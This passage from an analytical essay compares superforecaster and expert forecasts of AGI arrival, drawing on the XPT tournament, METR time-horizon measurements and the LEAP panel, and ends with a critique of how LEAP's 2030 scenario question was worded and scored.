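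The superforecasters had given a 97.7% chance that AI would win an Olympiad medal later than it did or never, and the experts 91.4%. Because the early medal ruled out both possibilities, it can't show whether the doubters had expected AI to need another ten years or to fail for good.

### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

The institute also tested whether more accurate forecasters held different long-run views. It sorted participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gave no basis for favoring one camp's long-run forecasts over another's.

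This is a weak test, because participants differed little in accuracy and luck plays a large part in 38 questions. It also concerns catastrophes rather than the date of AGI. Even a strong correlation would show only what good short-run forecasters believe about 2100, and they could be wrong. The record covers less than three of the 78 years between the tournament and its last cutoff. It offers some evidence about 2030, a little about 2050 and hardly any about 2100. It offers none about whether AGI will ever arrive, because none of its forecasts required anyone to distinguish a long delay from a permanent failure.

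The 2030 answers may not settle much either. If Bostrom has not affirmed AGI by then, the result would favour the superforecasters over the domain experts by only 99 to 91, whereas an affirmation would favour the experts by nine to one.

### The 2030 forecasts against the evidence of 2026

METR measures AI progress with a *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

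If that pace held until the end of 2030, the horizon would be about 180 working years, compared with about 1.5 working years at half the pace. Either would be remarkable, but the two give very different grounds for expecting AGI, and four years is a long time to extend any exponential trend.

The tasks also leave out much of what people do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that depend more on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which might matter to a philosopher deciding whether to affirm AGI. Developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers and training can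 reward the right ones. XPT teams had much the same dispute about narrow and general abilities as there is now about how far those gains carry over to work without such checks.

AI could also speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of this at the AI company Anthropic. Capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot verify much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

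Informed people draw very different dates from this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. One XPT team had cited Cotra's median of 2040 for transformative AI as a reason for earlier dates. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, producing systems better than any human expert before 2029.

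Erdil's 20% is a useful comparison because it comes from someone who expects a longer wait. A system better than every human expert would presumably count as AGI, so 20% before 2029 implies at least 20% by the end of 2030. That is twenty times the superforecasters' median of 1% for 2030 and more than twice the domain experts' 9%. Metaculus users, whose median for general AI is now April 2030, are even further from both groups. Bostrom would also have to affirm that the system exists, which lowers the probability somewhat, but hardly to 1%. The superforecasters' forecast therefore looks too low today, and the domain experts' probably does too. Neither has been proved wrong yet, and whether they were reasonable in October 2022 is a separate question.

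### Why fast progress says less about never

Progress since 2022 makes an early arrival more likely, but it doesn't do much to separate a late arrival from none. Take the superforecasters' medians as one person's forecast, with Bostrom's verdict matching the facts, and suppose that this person put 10 of the 25.2 points left after 2100 on never. Suppose also that the progress of the past four years was four times as likely in futures where AGI arrives by 2050 as in all the others. Bayes' rule then gives:

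| | Forecast in 2022 | After four years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| Between 2050 and 2100 | 54.3% | 33.6% |
| After 2100 | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Never | 10.0% | 6.2% |

The probability that AGI never arrives falls, but only because the first row now makes up a larger share of the total. The probability that it arrives after 2100 falls by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two stays at about three to two. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, this person still gives a 12.6% chance that it never will.

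Evidence changes that ratio only if it bears on a particular reason AGI might never arrive. Four years of progress are good evidence against the view that machines could never do such work. They are little evidence about whether people could keep a ban in force permanently, and fast progress might make governments more willing to try one. A shorter wait leaves less time for a catastrophe to happen before AGI, but more capable systems could also help cause one, as Samotsvety's F6 feared. On balance, the probability of never should probably have fallen since 2022, though benchmarks can't show by how much.

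### What a larger panel forecasts now

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, allows a rough check on how forecasts have moved. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. By comparison, five AI specialists had answered the Bostrom question. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same monthly surveys as the LEAP experts.

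In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts rarely differed, and where they did, the experts usually expected more progress. The experts' professions also made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups, 32 were statistically significant; chance alone would produce about 20. But people within each profession disagreed a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

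For one question, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median estimate was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. On two questions about dates, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did.

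The more important of these was about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, a system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For the year this happens, if it does, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

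Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2047, compared with the 20.5% that superforecasters in the XPT gave Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. The probability remaining after 2100 changed much less, from 25.2% to 20%. The experts' forecasts moved slightly the other way, from 45.5% to about 40% for 2050 and from 15% to 20% for the remainder. The people and the definitions of AGI differ, so these figures don't strictly show changes of mind. Still, the superforecasters' pattern is roughly what one would expect if progress mainly affects the early part of a forecast.

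The format is better than the XPT's date question, because someone who sees a 20% chance that AGI never arrives can say so without inventing a year. But the 20% still doesn't separate never from arrival after the cutoff, or from the chance that AGI exists and most panelists deny it. The panel also may not last long enough to settle the question, since the institute plans to run it until 2028 and few of its members will be alive to vote in 2100.

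The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on one other question, which used METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Both groups expected a horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR now reports, it would have reached eight hours by about October 2026. So the panel seems to have repeated the XPT's error on near-term AI, though some members may doubt that long software tasks are a good guide to AGI.

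A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, came closer to asking what could prevent AGI from ever arriving. Its panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and the date by which a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Most such events would delay AGI instead of preventing it. After a catastrophe near the 10% threshold, the survivors could resume the work, and a company barred from releasing a model can still develop its successor.

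### Three scenarios for 2030

In LEAP's first survey, the lowest answer to one question worked much like an open bin on Metaculus. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

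Slow progress was not stagnation. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write songs that people would judge equal to a major label's. Robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had announced its results, called this nearly AGI and objected that panelists had nothing lower to choose. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 had to count that future as slow, together with everyone who expected the scenario as written. The 28% therefore sets no lower limit on how much progress respondents expected, just as probability after an upper bound sets no last date for AGI. (The rapid scenario is open in the same way, since it has to absorb anything faster.)

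The critic also worried that calling such a future "slow" would raise respondents' expectations. Metaculus' median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. One of LEAP's researchers replied that the phrase "best matching" covered slower and faster futures, that the instructions allowed for uneven progress, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. Other questions covered the extremes. Some panelists had said that the slow scenario had already arrived.

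A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute added that respondents who thought the scenario too ambitious would have given it more than 28%. The critic replied that a high figure could equally have been taken as evidence that respondents had seen past the wording, so we can't tell from the result whether the wording biased it. That seems right. The claim that the slow scenario was far-fetched looks weaker now, at least for software, where METR's 27-hour tasks are already well beyond eight hours. But leaving out an option is still a flaw, even if few people would have needed it.

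A more technical complaint led to a correction. The institute had first reported the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it had asked for a share of panelists. A respondent who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another who is 99% sure of it would both enter 30%. The pseudonymous writer titotal worked out what an honest respondent should enter if the institute scores answers by squared error, as it does:

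answer = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b is the share who would choose it if progress is not rapid. If a is 85% and b is 20%, a person who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 35%. With the same shares, an answer of 23% implies that the person gives rapid progress only about a 5% chance. The answer equals the probability only under special conditions, such as when the panel always votes unanimously for the right scenario.

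Few respondents probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster who took part admitted misunderstanding the question. The institute argued for asking about the panel because its votes can be counted in 2030, while nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". Asking about the panel also separates a stubborn member's own view from what that person expects colleagues to say. The institute's Ezra Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report's findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

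In December 2025 the institute nevertheless changed the report and the announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids the ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. For the scenarios, titotal suggested asking directly how likely each one is and adding a separate question about the panel's vote that the institute could score. That would remove the ambiguity from the percentages, but the institute would also need a fourth option, for progress slower than all three scenarios, to show how much of the 28% belongs there.
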